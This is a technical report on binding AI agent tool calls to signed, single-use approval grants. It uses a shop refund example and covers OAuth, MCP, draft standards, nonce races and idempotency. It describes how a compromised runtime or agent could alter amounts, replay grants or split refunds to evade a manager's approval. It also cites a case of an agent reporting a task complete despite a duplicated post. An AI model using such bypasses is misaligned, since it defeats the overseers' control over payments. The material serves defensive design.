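The other results are encouraging but come from one developer machine and from an author at Faramesh Labs. None of 10,000 attempts to use an approval for a different action succeeded, and neither did any of 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy. The figure for "coverage", which Fatmi defines by counting executions that lacked a valid approval, is hard to reconcile with these results. Fatmi reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, which taken literally means that about seven in 10,000 attempts ran without approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to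 injected faults and deliberately malformed requests, so it is unclear whether any of those attempts ran.

### Hashing what the adapter will send

Suppose a compromised runtime sends the adapter a request to refund 1,200 euros, along with the manager's grant for 120 euros. It also sends a digest that it claims to have computed from the request's arguments but actually copied from the grant. If the adapter only compares this digest with the one in the grant, the two match and the adapter pays 1,200 euros.

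The adapter must therefore compute the digest itself, from the same data it uses to build the request. Wang requires this for ZeroGate and adds that the request must not change between the check and when it is sent. Otherwise another component could replace the contents after the check.

Wang tested this arrangement with 4,800 file writes to Microsoft's Azure storage service. The client hashed each file's final contents before the gate checked the pass, and every file Wang later downloaded matched its approved hash. Wang's company ran the test with a trustworthy client, so the results show that the hashes stay consistent in normal operation, but not that they would if someone attacked the client.

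If an adapter has to translate the arguments, even an honest one can send something other than what it hashed. Many payment services expect amounts in cents, so the adapter must turn `"120.00"` into `12000`. A bug that adds two more zeros would not change the argument digest. The shop can keep the translation code short and test it thoroughly, or have the issuer approve the request in the payment service's own format.

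### The refund grant in full

The issuer starts with the refund that the agent proposed. It replaces the label `original_card` with the card identifier from the shop's records, writes the amount with two decimal places and puts the arguments in canonical form:

```
{"amount":"120.00","currency":"EUR","destination":"card_8f21","order":"4471"}
```

It computes the SHA-256 digest of this line, here called `DIGEST-A`, and writes the grant:

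```
{
  "version": "1",
  "issuer": "shop-refund-issuer",
  "key_id": "refund-key-3",
  "requested_by": "customer-2093",
  "approved_by": "manager-07",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "session": "chat-58120",
  "tool": "payments",
  "function": "refund_create",
  "arguments_digest": {
    "algorithm": "SHA-256",
    "canonicalization": "JCS",
    "value": "DIGEST-A"
  },
  "destination": "card_8f21",
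  "adapter": "refund-adapter-1",
  "policy_version": 42,
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T09:15:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T09:16:00Z",
  "nonce": "q7Yt0mVx2LkR9sBd4HcNfA",
  "signature": "SIGNATURE-A"
}
```

The issuer produces `SIGNATURE-A` by putting everything except the signature field into canonical form and signing the result with its private key. In Wang's implementation, the issuer signs a hash of the pass together with a fixed label that identifies it as a pass. The label prevents a signature made for another purpose from being accepted as an approval.

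The runtime now sends the grant and the arguments to the adapter. If the runtime is compromised, it can try several changes:

| What the attacker changes | Why the adapter refuses |
|---|---|
| The amount in the arguments, from 120.00 to 1200.00 | The new arguments have a different digest |
| The card in the arguments | The digest differs, and the card no longer matches the grant's destination |
| The arguments and the digest in the grant | The signature no longer fits the grant |
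| Everything, including the signature | Only the issuer's private key can produce a valid signature |

The attacker would otherwise have to find a second set of arguments with the same SHA-256 digest, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

Even a harmless change to the call also requires a new grant. In Wang's refund example, a policy allows up to 60 units and the issuer has approved a refund of 40. A later request for 30 is within the policy, but it needs a new grant because it is a different action. Likewise, if the customer and the agent agree on a smaller refund after the manager has approved 120 euros, the issuer has to write another grant.

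### A shared key or a key pair

The issuer can protect the grant with a message authentication code or a public-key signature. A message authentication code, usually HMAC, uses the same secret key to create and check the code. With a public-key signature, the issuer signs with a private key, and the adapter checks the signature with a public key that cannot create new ones. Ed25519, the signature scheme in both ZeroGate and *HDP*, has 32-byte keys and 64-byte signatures, so size is rarely a reason to avoid it.

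| | One HMAC key for all adapters | A separate HMAC key for each adapter | Public-key signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify a grant | The issuer and every adapter | The issuer and the intended adapter | Anyone with the public key |
| Who can forge one | The issuer and every adapter | The issuer and that adapter | Only the issuer |
| What the refund adapter's stolen checking key allows | Forged grants for every tool | Forged refund grants | No forged grants |

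If all adapters share one HMAC key, an intruder who reads the newsletter adapter's memory could forge a grant for a refund. Separate keys limit the damage to one adapter. A public-key signature also helps in a dispute, because an auditor can verify an old grant without being able to forge one.

A public key does not need to be secret, but it must be protected from replacement. An attacker who can replace it in the adapter's settings can sign grants with their own private key. Wang notes that an adapter cannot establish trust in an issuer by fetching the public key from an unauthenticated address. The shop should install the key through a channel that the runtime cannot alter.

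Neither method helps if an attacker takes over the refund adapter completely. The adapter has the payment credential, so the attacker can skip the check and pay refunds without any grant. The signature only stops the attacker from using that adapter to forge grants for other adapters.

### Keeping the signing key away from the runtime

The model cannot forge a code if it has no access to the key. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) relies on this to detect invented tool results. The runtime creates an HMAC-protected receipt for every call it carries out, so a call that the model claims to have made but that has no receipt can be identified as invented. Receipts record past calls and do not permit future ones as grants do, but a compromised runtime can forge any number of either because it has the key.

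*Epistemic Guard* (2026), another receipt system, separates its keys more carefully. It derives five Ed25519 key pairs for different kinds of information, such as confirmed user statements and verified tool results. Its public interface provides no way to sign model-written text or untrusted tool content. However, all five pairs come from one master seed, so a process that can read the seed can create every kind of signature.

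The grant issuer's private key should be on a machine or in a service that the runtime cannot read. Das's sample evidence record has a signature from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates its contents from other software on the machine. But hiding the key is not enough if the issuer will sign whatever the runtime submits. The issuer has to check the policy and write the grant itself, and it must take the manager's approval from the manager's own login, not from a message that the runtime relays.

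The runtime can carry the finished grant to the adapter, since any change would invalidate the signature. The issuer can also send it to the adapter directly. Either way, the model doesn't need to see it. Even in Leong's prototype, which shows the model a signed token, only the check outside the model prevents a deletion. A token in the model's context may also end up in logs, stored memory or a message to a customer.

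A leaked grant permits only one refund to one card, but it may still let someone trigger that refund early, for example before the customer has returned the goods. A simple alternative is to give the model only a reference number and whether the issuer approved the call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* does something similar by passing the model a receipt's identifier along with the tool's output.

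### Who approves the call

The issuer can apply the policy to most calls without asking a person. For example, a grant to refund 15 euros to the original card on a recent order can be ready in milliseconds. The shop should reserve human approval for calls that are costly or hard to reverse, and for cases that its policy cannot settle.

Das recommends escalating or refusing financial, physical and other high-risk calls when the source of the instruction is unknown. He also warns against session-wide consent, in which a user approves tool use once and that approval covers every later call in the session. Such consent contains no digest of the arguments, so approval of a search can later serve as approval of a transfer. Even when a person approves a call, the adapter still has to check the grant.

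Fatmi's design lets this process include a slow human decision. When a call needs approval, Faramesh returns "defer" and suspends it. Once the manager approves, Faramesh records the approval as a new fact and evaluates the same canonical action again, instead of running the call directly. If the shop lowered its refund limit overnight, the new limit applies even if the manager approves the call in the morning. The issuer should create the grant only after this second evaluation, so that the one-minute grant doesn't expire while the call is waiting for approval.

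The approval screen should show the manager the order, amount and card from the canonical arguments that the issuer will hash. If it shows a summary written by the model, she may approve "refund for a damaged lamp" while the arguments contain the wrong amount or card. Even the exact text of a shell command may not show everything the command will do.

Asking a person about every call would probably make these approvals less careful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. A reviewer who approves more than nine requests in ten has little reason to study the next one closely. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the proposed actions may have been fine. Claude Code's users are also mostly developers,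 so a shop manager might behave differently.

Anthropic cut prompts by 84% by running the agent in a sandbox that allows routine actions and blocks network access by default. The shop can get a similar reduction by handling small refunds automatically under its policy and sending only those above 100 euros to the manager. It should apply that threshold to the running total of refunds for each order, because an agent could otherwise split a 120-euro refund into two of 60 and issue both without her approval.

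## Carrying grants with OAuth, MCP and current drafts

The refund grant is a custom format, so the shop would have to write its own code to issue, send and check it. Many companies already run OAuth, and the shop could extend OAuth tokens to carry most of the grant's fields.

### What an ordinary access token permits

In OAuth, an authorization server issues an access token after a user or an administrator agrees to the access. The client, here the agent runtime, sends the token with each request. The resource server, here the refund adapter, checks the token before it acts. A typical token for the support agent might contain:

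```
scope:     refunds:write
audience:  https://refunds.shop.example
expires:   one hour after issue
```

The scope names a kind of access. Until the hour is over, the token that lets the runtime refund 120 euros on order 4471 also lets it refund 1,200 euros on that order, repeat the 120-euro refund, or refund any other order in the shop. If the runtime also has a refresh token, which a client exchanges for new access tokens, it can continue after the hour ends.

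Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one from a log can use it. The authorization server's signature doesn't prevent this because the signed text contains no order, amount or card. A one-minute lifetime would give a thief less time, but a compromised runtime can send many refunds in a minute. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

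### What each standard binds

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has published five numbered standards, called RFCs, that can narrow the token or protect the request.

Resource indicators (RFC 8707) let the client name the service it wants to use by sending the service's address in a `resource` parameter. The authorization server can then restrict the token's audience to that service. The newsletter adapter would refuse a token restricted to the refund adapter, but the refund adapter would still accept that token for any refund.

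Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) add structured details to the token request. The client sends a list of JSON objects, and the `type` of each object determines its other fields. The shop could define a type for refunds:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "shop_refund",
  "order": "4471",
  "amount": "120.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "destination": "card_8f21"
}]
```

Of the five standards, this one comes closest to the grant. The manager can read the details, and the authorization server can copy them into the signed token. But whoever defines the type has to decide whether the amount is an exact sum or a ceiling. The adapter must also compare the details with the request it receives, because if it checks only the signature and scope, a refund of 1,200 euros still goes through.

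DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) protects against the use of stolen tokens. The client creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short proof containing the HTTP method, the URL without its query string, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce this proof.

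The DPoP proof does not cover the request body, which usually contains the order, amount and card, so the proof stays valid if someone changes 120.00 to 1200.00 in the body. DPoP also does little against a compromised runtime, which can use its private key to sign a new proof for each new refund request.

HTTP message signatures (RFC 9421) can cover the body indirectly. The sender puts a hash of the body in a `Content-Digest` header, which a companion standard defines, and includes that header in the signature. The adapter must recompute the hash from the bytes it received. It must also require the signature to cover the header, because the signer can choose which parts of a request to sign.

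The runtime's signature on a request for 1,200 euros proves only that the runtime sent it. If the issuer signs the exact request in advance, that signature can serve as approval. The hash covers the raw bytes, so the two sides don't need a canonical form, but the adapter will refuse the call if a proxy reformats the JSON.

Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a client trade one token for another, which may have a different audience or a narrower scope. If the client also submits a token that identifies the agent, the new token can name both the customer and the agent acting for her. The standard doesn't limit the new token to one call, but the shop can require an exchange before each refund and apply its policy then.

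| Mechanism | Fields it can bind | What is missing for one refund |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bearer token | Scope, expiry, often the user and client | Order, amount, card, holder's key, single use |
| Resource indicator | The adapter's address | Function, order, amount, card, single use |
| Rich authorization request | Any field in the type, including order, amount and card | Holder's key, single use |
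| DPoP | Client's key, token, HTTP method and address | Order, amount and card in the body, limit on new proofs |
| Message signature with content digest | Signer's key and the signed parts, including the body | Approval, unless the issuer signs; single use |
| Token exchange | User and acting agent, if the new token names both | Everything the authorization server leaves out of the new token |

None of these mechanisms makes a token single-use by itself. DPoP proofs have unique identifiers, and signed tokens and messages can have them too. An identifier prevents reuse only if the adapter records it and refuses it the next time.

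### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that agent runtimes use to find and call tools on separate servers. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. In the shop, an MCP server could offer `refund_create` and act as the tool adapter.

The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) still listed it as the latest in mid-November. Its main access rules are in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which makes authorization optional. Servers that support authorization and communicate over HTTP should follow these rules. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment. The runtime often starts these local servers and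 may therefore be able to read their credentials.

For HTTP connections with authorization, the main requirements are:

- The client must name the intended server in the `resource` parameter, both when it asks for authorization and when it requests the token. It must do so even if the authorization server doesn't support the parameter.
- The client must send the token in a header with every HTTP request, and never in the address.
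- If the authorization server's response names its issuer, the client must check that this is the server it meant to use. This protects against a malicious authorization server that tries to obtain another server's codes or tokens.
- The MCP server must verify that the token was meant for it, and refuse the request otherwise.
- The MCP server must not pass the client's token on to another service. To call the payment company it needs a separate token from that company's authorization server.

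The ban on passing tokens through supports binding enforcement. If the shop's MCP server forwarded the runtime's token to the payment company, the runtime would hold a token that the company accepts. It could skip the MCP server and request refunds directly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that clients with such tokens can bypass rate limits and request validation, and that the company's logs may show the wrong sender, making incidents harder to investigate.

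According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), resource indicators bind a token to its audience only if the authorization server supports them. If the authorization server ignores them, the MCP server must verify the intended recipient another way or refuse the token.

Even a compliant server may accept one token for thousands of different refunds. The rules cover who may use the server and with which scopes, but they don't require a token to specify the arguments of a call or to work only once. They recommend short token lifetimes but set no maximum. Of the five standards above, MCP lists only resource indicators among the specifications it builds on.

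DPoP would add less here than it does for many web services. An MCP server normally receives all its tool calls as POST requests to one address, so a proof for an order lookup has the same method and address as a proof for a refund.

Requesting more access can make tokens broader over time. When a token's scope is too narrow, the server can reply with the scopes that the operation needs. The client should then request a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before. This spares the user repeated consent screens, but a support agent that starts with order lookups and later makes one refund ends up with a token that allows both until it expires. The specification lets clients handle the refusal in other ways, so the shop can have the runtime request a one-call token instead.

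The grant's session field also needs extra handling, because MCP no longer has sessions at the protocol level. A server that has to remember something between calls creates an identifier, and the client sends it back as a tool argument. The server must not treat knowledge of this identifier as proof of identity, so the shop has to link `chat-58120` to the customer in its own records.

Older servers may lack even the audience check. According to Dhamsania's version history, MCP had no authorization framework at its launch in November 2024, gained one based on OAuth in March 2025, and required resource indicators from June 2025. A shop that connects to an existing server should send it a token meant for another service and confirm that the server refuses the token.

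### Transaction Tokens

A request often passes through several internal services, and the last one may receive only the identity of the service that called it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a short-lived signed token that carries the identities of the user and the requesting software, along with the authorization context, through the whole chain. For the refund, a service at the edge of the shop's network would exchange the runtime's access token for a Transaction Token, which would identify the customer to both the order service and the refund adapter.

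API Evangelist's *Transaction Tokens*, a third-party summary, lists claims for a transaction identifier, the transaction's context, the requester's context, the requesting software and the scope. The shop could put the order, amount and card in the transaction context. The adapter would still have to compare those values with the actual call.

A Transaction Token differs from a single-use grant in two ways. It has to work more than once, because several services receive the same token and rely on it. It is also valid only inside one trusted domain, such as the shop's own systems, so an outside payment company would not accept it.

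The proposal is further along than the other drafts in this area. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted it, and the eleventh revision appeared on 30 July 2026. In August the group's record showed consensus, but a supporting write-up was still pending. The group planned to submit the text in December 2026 to the steering group that approves standards. Slides from an earlier IETF meeting list two implementations, Keycloak and Tokenetes.

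*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding the agent's identity to transaction tokens. It is an individual draft and expires on 23 November 2026 unless its author renews it.

### Coetzee's token for one transaction

Anyone can post an individual draft, such as Das's, without the IETF's endorsement. The file name of an individual draft has an author's surname after `draft-`, as in `draft-coetzee-oauth`, while the names of the OAuth working group's drafts begin with `draft-ietf-oauth`.

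*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) describes a token that is closer to the refund grant than any published standard is. A root token limits what an agent may do, optional delegated tokens narrow those limits, and a transaction token covers one action for a few seconds.

Suppose the shop's root token allows refunds of up to 200 euros, and the support agent delegates refunds of up to 100 euros to a second agent. The adapter checks the whole chain and applies every limit in it, so the 100-euro limit still applies if the second agent passes on a token that omits it.

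The transaction token can include a digest of the tool's name, its parameters and the target service. The adapter recomputes this digest from the actual call. It also checks that the sender has the right private key, and Coetzee suggests doing this with DPoP or HTTP message signatures.

The digest is optional in the token format, so the shop has to turn on enforcement in its adapter, which must then refuse any token without a digest. Coetzee also lists eight basic verification steps that the adapter can perform offline. None of them checks whether someone has already used the token, so an adapter that performed only these steps would pay the same refund twice if a token were reused. The requirement to check for reuse appears later, under security considerations, as a cache of used tokens that fails closed.

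The draft's third revision, from July 2026, has experimental status and expires on 20 January 2027. Earlier revisions mistakenly cited RFC 9700, a guide to OAuth security, as the specification for Transaction Tokens and based some claims on it, which shows why individual drafts need careful reading. In the third revision, Coetzee removed this dependency and, after a security review of the reference implementation, tightened how the issuer creates tokens.

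### Schrock's budget for several actions

The shop may not want a separate approval for every small refund. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, proposes a signed receipt that permits several actions within a budget. The receipt contains the issuer, the agent, the permitted actions, the amount and currency, the expiry, and a hash of the approval it is based on. In one example, a receipt lets a purchasing agent spend up to 2,500 dollars over one day.

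A budget can also stop an agent from splitting a refund to avoid approval, which a grant for one call cannot do alone. With a budget of 100 euros per order, the adapter would refuse the second payment of 60 euros.

The signed receipt cannot enforce this alone, because its text doesn't change as the budget is spent. Every adapter that accepts the receipt must reserve the amount in one shared record before paying. If two adapters kept separate records, the purchasing agent could spend 5,000 dollars. When a payment times out and nobody can prove that it failed, the money counts as spent under Schrock's rules.

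The only scope format that every implementation must support for a budget is a list of exact action identifiers. A permission such as "any refund below 20 euros on a recent order" needs an additional format with precise comparison rules. Schrock also states that a receipt does not show that a person reviewed each later payment.

This is also an individual, experimental draft. Its sixth revision dates from September 2026 and expires on 13 March 2027. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, a company with the same name as the proposed format.

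### Capability tokens in SD-JWT format

OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Scoped Agent Capability Token* describes software packages that create a token for each tool call after a policy check. The token specifies the tool, action, resource and time window. It uses SD-JWT, a signed token format that lets the holder reveal some fields and hide others. The tool's server checks the signature, the fields and the expiry before it runs the call.

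This is much narrower than `refunds:write`, but the listed fields don't include a digest of the arguments, nor do the listed checks include a record of used tokens. A token for a refund on order 4471 could therefore permit a refund of the wrong amount or a repeat of the correct refund. The shop would have to add both the digest and the record, and refuse any token in which the amount or the card is hidden, since the adapter cannot compare a hidden value with the call. The project labels the packages a "preview".

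### A combination for the refund call

The shop can build its grant from published standards if the refund adapter is itself an MCP server. The steps are:

1. The runtime has an ordinary access token that lets it list tools and look up orders. The adapter refuses this token for `refund_create`.
2. To propose a refund, the runtime makes a token exchange request to the adapter's authorization server. It includes the customer's token, the agent's token, the adapter's address as `resource`, and the refund's `authorization_details`.
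3. The authorization server acts as the issuer. It takes the card from the shop's records, applies the refund policy and gets the manager's approval if the amount is above 100 euros.
4. It signs an access token for this one refund, and the runtime sends that token with the call.
5. The adapter checks the token against the arguments, records its identifier and pays the refund with a separate credential of its own.

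The signed token contains these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example/mcp",
  "sub": "customer-2093",
  "act": {"sub": "support-agent"},
  "iat": 1791364500,
  "exp": 1791364560,
  "jti": "q7Yt0mVx2LkR9sBd4HcNfA",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "shop_refund",
    "order": "4471",
    "amount": "120.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "destination": "card_8f21"
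  }],
  "function": "refund_create",
  "arguments_digest": "DIGEST-A",
  "policy_version": 42
}
```

Using the grant as the access token avoids a conflict with MCP's token rules. A client may send an MCP server only tokens issued by that server's authorization server, and the MCP server may not accept or forward tokens meant for another service. If a general MCP server stood in front of a separate refund adapter, it could not forward a grant addressed to that adapter, so the issuer would have to send the grant to the adapter directly.

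The combination leaves out DPoP because MCP requires the `Bearer` form of the authorization header and DPoP uses its own, so standard clients and servers might not work together. Leaving it out adds little risk because someone who steals this token can only trigger the refund that the manager approved.

The standards don't supply everything the shop needs. The implementer must still add:

- A definition of the `shop_refund` type, which requires an exact match for every field and treats the amount as an exact sum.
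- Code in the adapter that checks the custom claims `function`, `arguments_digest` and `policy_version`. The adapter must refuse a refund if any of them is missing, or the runtime could go back to using an ordinary token.
- A way to wait for the manager. Token exchange has no standard reply for a pending approval, so the runtime has to ask again later.
- A change to the MCP client, since many clients reuse one token for all calls to a server.
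- A record of used `jti` values that every copy of the adapter shares. Without it, the runtime could repeat the refund until the token expires.

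## Checking and consuming the grant at the tool adapter

The runtime has sent the refund adapter the signed grant and the arguments for order 4471. Before issuing the refund, the adapter must check that the grant covers exactly this refund and has not been used. It can check the match by comparing values, but checking for earlier use requires a record that stays correct when several workers run at once or one of them crashes.

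### The procedure in order

The shop's adapter could work as follows. `require` refuses the call if its condition is false or if an error occurs during the check.

```
def refund(arguments, grant):
    # 1. Build the request that the payment service will receive
    arguments = canonical_form(arguments)
    request = build_payment_request(arguments)

    # 2. Recompute the digest from the same arguments
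    digest = sha256(arguments)

    # 3. Verify the signature with a key installed in advance
    key = trusted_key(grant.issuer, grant.key_id)
    require(signature_is_valid(grant, key))

    # 4. Compare the grant with the request
    require(grant.arguments_digest == digest)
    require(grant.tool == "payments")
    require(grant.function == "refund_create")
    require(grant.destination == request.card)
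    require(grant.adapter == "refund-adapter-1")

    with database.write_transaction():
        # 5. Check the time and the policy version
        now = clock()
        require(grant.issued_at <= now < grant.expires_at)
        require(grant.policy_version == database.policy_version)

        # 6. Consume the nonce and keep the request
        require(insert_if_absent(grant.issuer, grant.nonce, request))

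    # 7. Send the request
    result = payment_service.send(request)

    # 8. Record the outcome
    save_outcome(grant.nonce, result)
```

Steps 5 and 6 run in one database transaction, so a grant that fails the time check stays unconsumed. The adapter sends the request only after the database confirms it has saved the transaction.

| Step | If the adapter skips it | If it runs at the wrong point |
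|---|---|---|
| Build the request and its digest | The adapter may check one refund and send another | After the checks, a changed value can enter the request |
| Verify the signature | Anyone can write a grant | After the nonce is gone, a forged grant with a copied nonce can use up the real one |
| Compare tool, destination and adapter | A grant for another purpose works here | After consumption, a misdirected call wastes a valid grant |
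| Check expiry and policy version | Old approvals keep working | Before a long wait for the database, the grant can expire unnoticed |
| Consume the nonce | A copy of the grant pays again | After sending, a crash or a second worker can repeat the refund |
| Record the outcome | The shop cannot tell whether the customer got her money | Before sending, the shop's books show a refund that may never happen |

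The expiry check is easy to misplace. ZeroGate, the system of signed single-use passes that Wang describes, originally read the clock before it waited for the database's write lock, so a pass could expire during the wait and still be accepted. Wang found the defect, moved the clock reading inside the transaction and reran all the cloud and fault tests.

The adapter also needs to check that a grant is neither expired nor dated in the future. Leong found that a memory record dated ten minutes in the future passed a freshness check because the software calculated a negative age and treated it as recent. Only someone with the signing key could have exploited this, but the same error could occur by accident if the issuer's clock was set wrong.

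Even a correct check becomes stale if the adapter pauses before step 7. Schrock therefore sets a deadline for entering the component that causes the effect, and adds a second check, immediately before entry, that nobody has frozen new actions. The shop could add the same check just before `payment_service.send`.

Wang also tested gates that lacked some of the checks. Adapting 73 handwritten scenarios to four kinds of action and repeating them five times gave 1,360 inputs that the gate should not have allowed. The full set of checks let none through. Removing the comparison of the exact action let 140 through, and removing the checks for outdated policy and state let 240 through. A gate that checked only whether the operation and resource were permitted let through 1,300. These counts depend on the scenarios Wang wrote, so they aren't failure rates for real systems, but they show that the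 other checks do not make up for a missing one.

### Why a signature cannot stop a copy

If the runtime sends the same grant twice, signature verification gives the same result both times, because both copies contain the same bytes and the adapter verifies them with the same public key. The digest, destination and policy checks also give the same results if the arguments and policy haven't changed. Both copies can pass the expiry check too, since they can arrive within the grant's one-minute lifetime. The adapter can therefore accept the first copy and refuse the second only if it keeps a record of the first.

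The same argument shows why separate memories are not enough. Suppose two copies of the refund adapter, A and B, each keep their own list of used nonces. If A accepts the grant, B's list doesn't change, so B has the same information as if nobody had used the grant. B would have to accept the grant in that case, so it accepts it here too, and the customer receives 240 euros. The shop can prevent this only if news of A's acceptance reaches B before B decides, or if B is not allowed to accept that grant at all.

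If two regions each have their own database, a copied pass is unused in both, so both admit it. Wang gives this case as a counterexample to any general claim that ZeroGate prevents reuse. ZeroGate's reference version stores nonces in SQLite, a database that runs inside the program using it. In the mode ZeroGate uses, all processes that share the database must run on one machine. Kodathala gives operators a similar warning about aiAuthZ, which records a nonce for every signed user message. The single-machine version of aiAuthZ keeps nonces in the process's own memory, so several processes without a shared store would accept replays that the operator believes they refuse.

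Leong presented 452 used tokens a second time, and the prototype refused them all. This confirms that the record of used tokens works in the simplest case. But each second attempt came immediately after the first, in the same process, so the result gives no evidence about two adapters or two simultaneous attempts.

The shop can let all its adapters use one database, or it can divide the grants between regions. The grant's `adapter` field already supports dividing them. If the regional adapters have different names, each accepts only its own grants and can safely keep its own list. Moving unused grants out of a failed region is harder, because the shop must first make sure that the old adapter cannot come back online and use them, a precaution called fencing.

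Some designs keep no record of used nonces. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) limits replay through time checks and accumulated state that reveals suspicious patterns of requests. This may catch an agent that repeats a transfer ten times, but it is a poor fit for refunds because one extra payment may not form a pattern.

The shop can eventually delete used nonces. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) adds a verifier to an agent payment protocol, with nonces deleted automatically after a limited period. The shop must keep each nonce at least until every adapter's clock has passed the grant's expiry. Otherwise, an adapter could accept a copy of the grant that arrives after the deletion. Restoring a backup from before the refund causes the same problem, because the backup doesn't contain the used nonce.

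### Two workers and one grant

Even with a shared database, the adapter can pay twice if it reads the nonce's status and updates it in separate operations:

| Moment | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the nonce: unused | |
| 2 | | Reads the nonce: unused |
| 3 | Marks it used | |
| 4 | | Marks it used |
| 5 | Refunds 120 euros | |
| 6 | | Refunds 120 euros |

Each worker ran as instructed, and the database correctly shows one used nonce afterwards. The error comes from the gap between reading and writing. A faster database shortens the gap but does not remove it, and an attacker can exploit it by sending many copies at once.

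The adapter needs a single operation that tests and writes together. In a database with a uniqueness rule for each combination of issuer and nonce, it can run:

```
INSERT INTO used_grants (issuer, nonce, request, state)
VALUES ('shop-refund-issuer', 'q7Yt0mVx2LkR9sBd4HcNfA',
        :request, 'consumed')
ON CONFLICT (issuer, nonce) DO NOTHING;
```

If the database reports one new row, the worker may send the refund. If it reports none, another worker has already claimed the grant, and the adapter refuses the call. When both workers run the statement at the same moment, the database finishes one statement before applying the rule to the other. If the issuer registers every grant in the same database in advance, the adapter can instead run an update that changes the grant's state to "used" only if it is still "unused", and proceed only if one row changed.

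Wang tested this with eight separate processes that presented the same pass to one ZeroGate database, and the gate admitted one. When eight processes presented eight different passes against a shared limit of three units, the gate admitted three. Wang ran each test once, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it might fail. Neither test covered a database spread over several machines.

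Such a database can reintroduce the race. Many databases have one main server that copies its changes to a standby shortly after making them. If the main server accepts the nonce and fails before copying it, the standby takes over with no record that the grant was used. The shop should set the database to confirm a write only after the standby has it too. This slows every refund slightly and blocks refunds when the standby is unreachable.

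### Crashes between consuming and sending

The adapter consumes the nonce in its own database and sends the refund to another company's system. The consequences of a crash between these two steps depend on which step comes first.

If the adapter consumes the nonce and crashes before sending the refund, the customer gets nothing, because the adapter refuses the grant as used if the runtime tries it again. If the adapter sends the refund and crashes before recording the nonce, the grant still looks unused. The runtime tries again, and the customer gets a second refund, for a total of 240 euros.

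Putting the consumption and the record of the outcome into one local transaction doesn't solve this, because the payment service isn't part of that transaction. If the adapter restarts after a crash and finds the nonce consumed but no outcome recorded, it may have crashed before or after the payment service received the request. Its database is the same in both cases, so a recovery rule that uses only the database must treat them the same way. Resending the request refunds the customer twice if the first request arrived, and not resending it leaves the customer without a refund if it didn't. The adapter therefore can't guarantee exactly one refund without help from the payment service.

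*PACE* (2026), which describes another one-use token for agents' tool calls, makes the same distinction: its guarantee limits how often somebody spends a token, not how often the outside effect happens. Its executor saves a dispatch record before it makes the call. After a crash, the absence of this record proves that the call never left, and only then does the executor retry. The shop's adapter can do this with one extra line before step 7:

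```
save_state(grant.nonce, "sending")
result = payment_service.send(request, idempotency_key=grant.nonce)
save_outcome(grant.nonce, result)
```

If the adapter finds a consumed nonce without the "sending" mark, it can safely send the refund. If it finds the mark but no outcome, the record doesn't show whether the customer was paid.

The sequence of steps in the shop's procedure risks a missing refund to avoid a repeated one. That suits payments, because a customer will probably report a missing refund but may not report an extra one. For a reminder that a parcel is ready, the shop might accept an occasional duplicate instead.

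### Idempotency keys and reconciliation

If the payment service supports idempotency keys, it stores the `idempotency_key` from the code above with the result of the request. When a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't pay again. The adapter can then retry after a crash or timeout without knowing whether the first request arrived.

The key has to stay the same for every attempt at one refund and differ for every separate refund. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds it by hashing the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a rounded timestamp. If the time is rounded to ten-minute blocks, a refund first sent at 09:19:59 and retried at 09:20:01 gets two keys, and the service may pay it twice. Two separate but identical refunds within the same block get the same key,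 and the service drops one. The grant's nonce avoids both problems.

The adapter must send the key with the first request, because the service cannot match a retry to a request that had no key. The protection ends when the service deletes the key, so the adapter should stop automatic retries before the retention period ends. Wang notes that Stripe documents parameter checks and retention rules for its idempotency keys but does not guarantee that a request will never run twice.

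If the service doesn't support idempotency keys, the adapter can check whether a refund for this order already exists. This comparison of the adapter's own record with the service's is called reconciliation. It works well if the check finds a refund, but if it doesn't, the first request may still be on its way.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) shows this in a test that injected faults into agents' tool calls. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn, and the call timed out. The model listed the account's posts before publishing again, as a careful person would. The delayed first request then took effect at the 90-second mark, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed. In another run, the same model attached an idempotency key from the start, and a retry without any check produced only one post. These individual case studies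 illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

For refunds, the adapter should wait longer than the payment service could take to process a delayed request before treating a "not found" as final. If the service doesn't specify a maximum delay, a person should review the case. Schrock calls this outcome indeterminate because the adapter can prove neither that the action succeeded nor that it had no effect. During recovery, only one worker should be able to act on a grant. In Schrock's draft, each reservation has a secret value that a worker must present to complete it, which prevents a stalled worker from completing the reservation after another has taken over.

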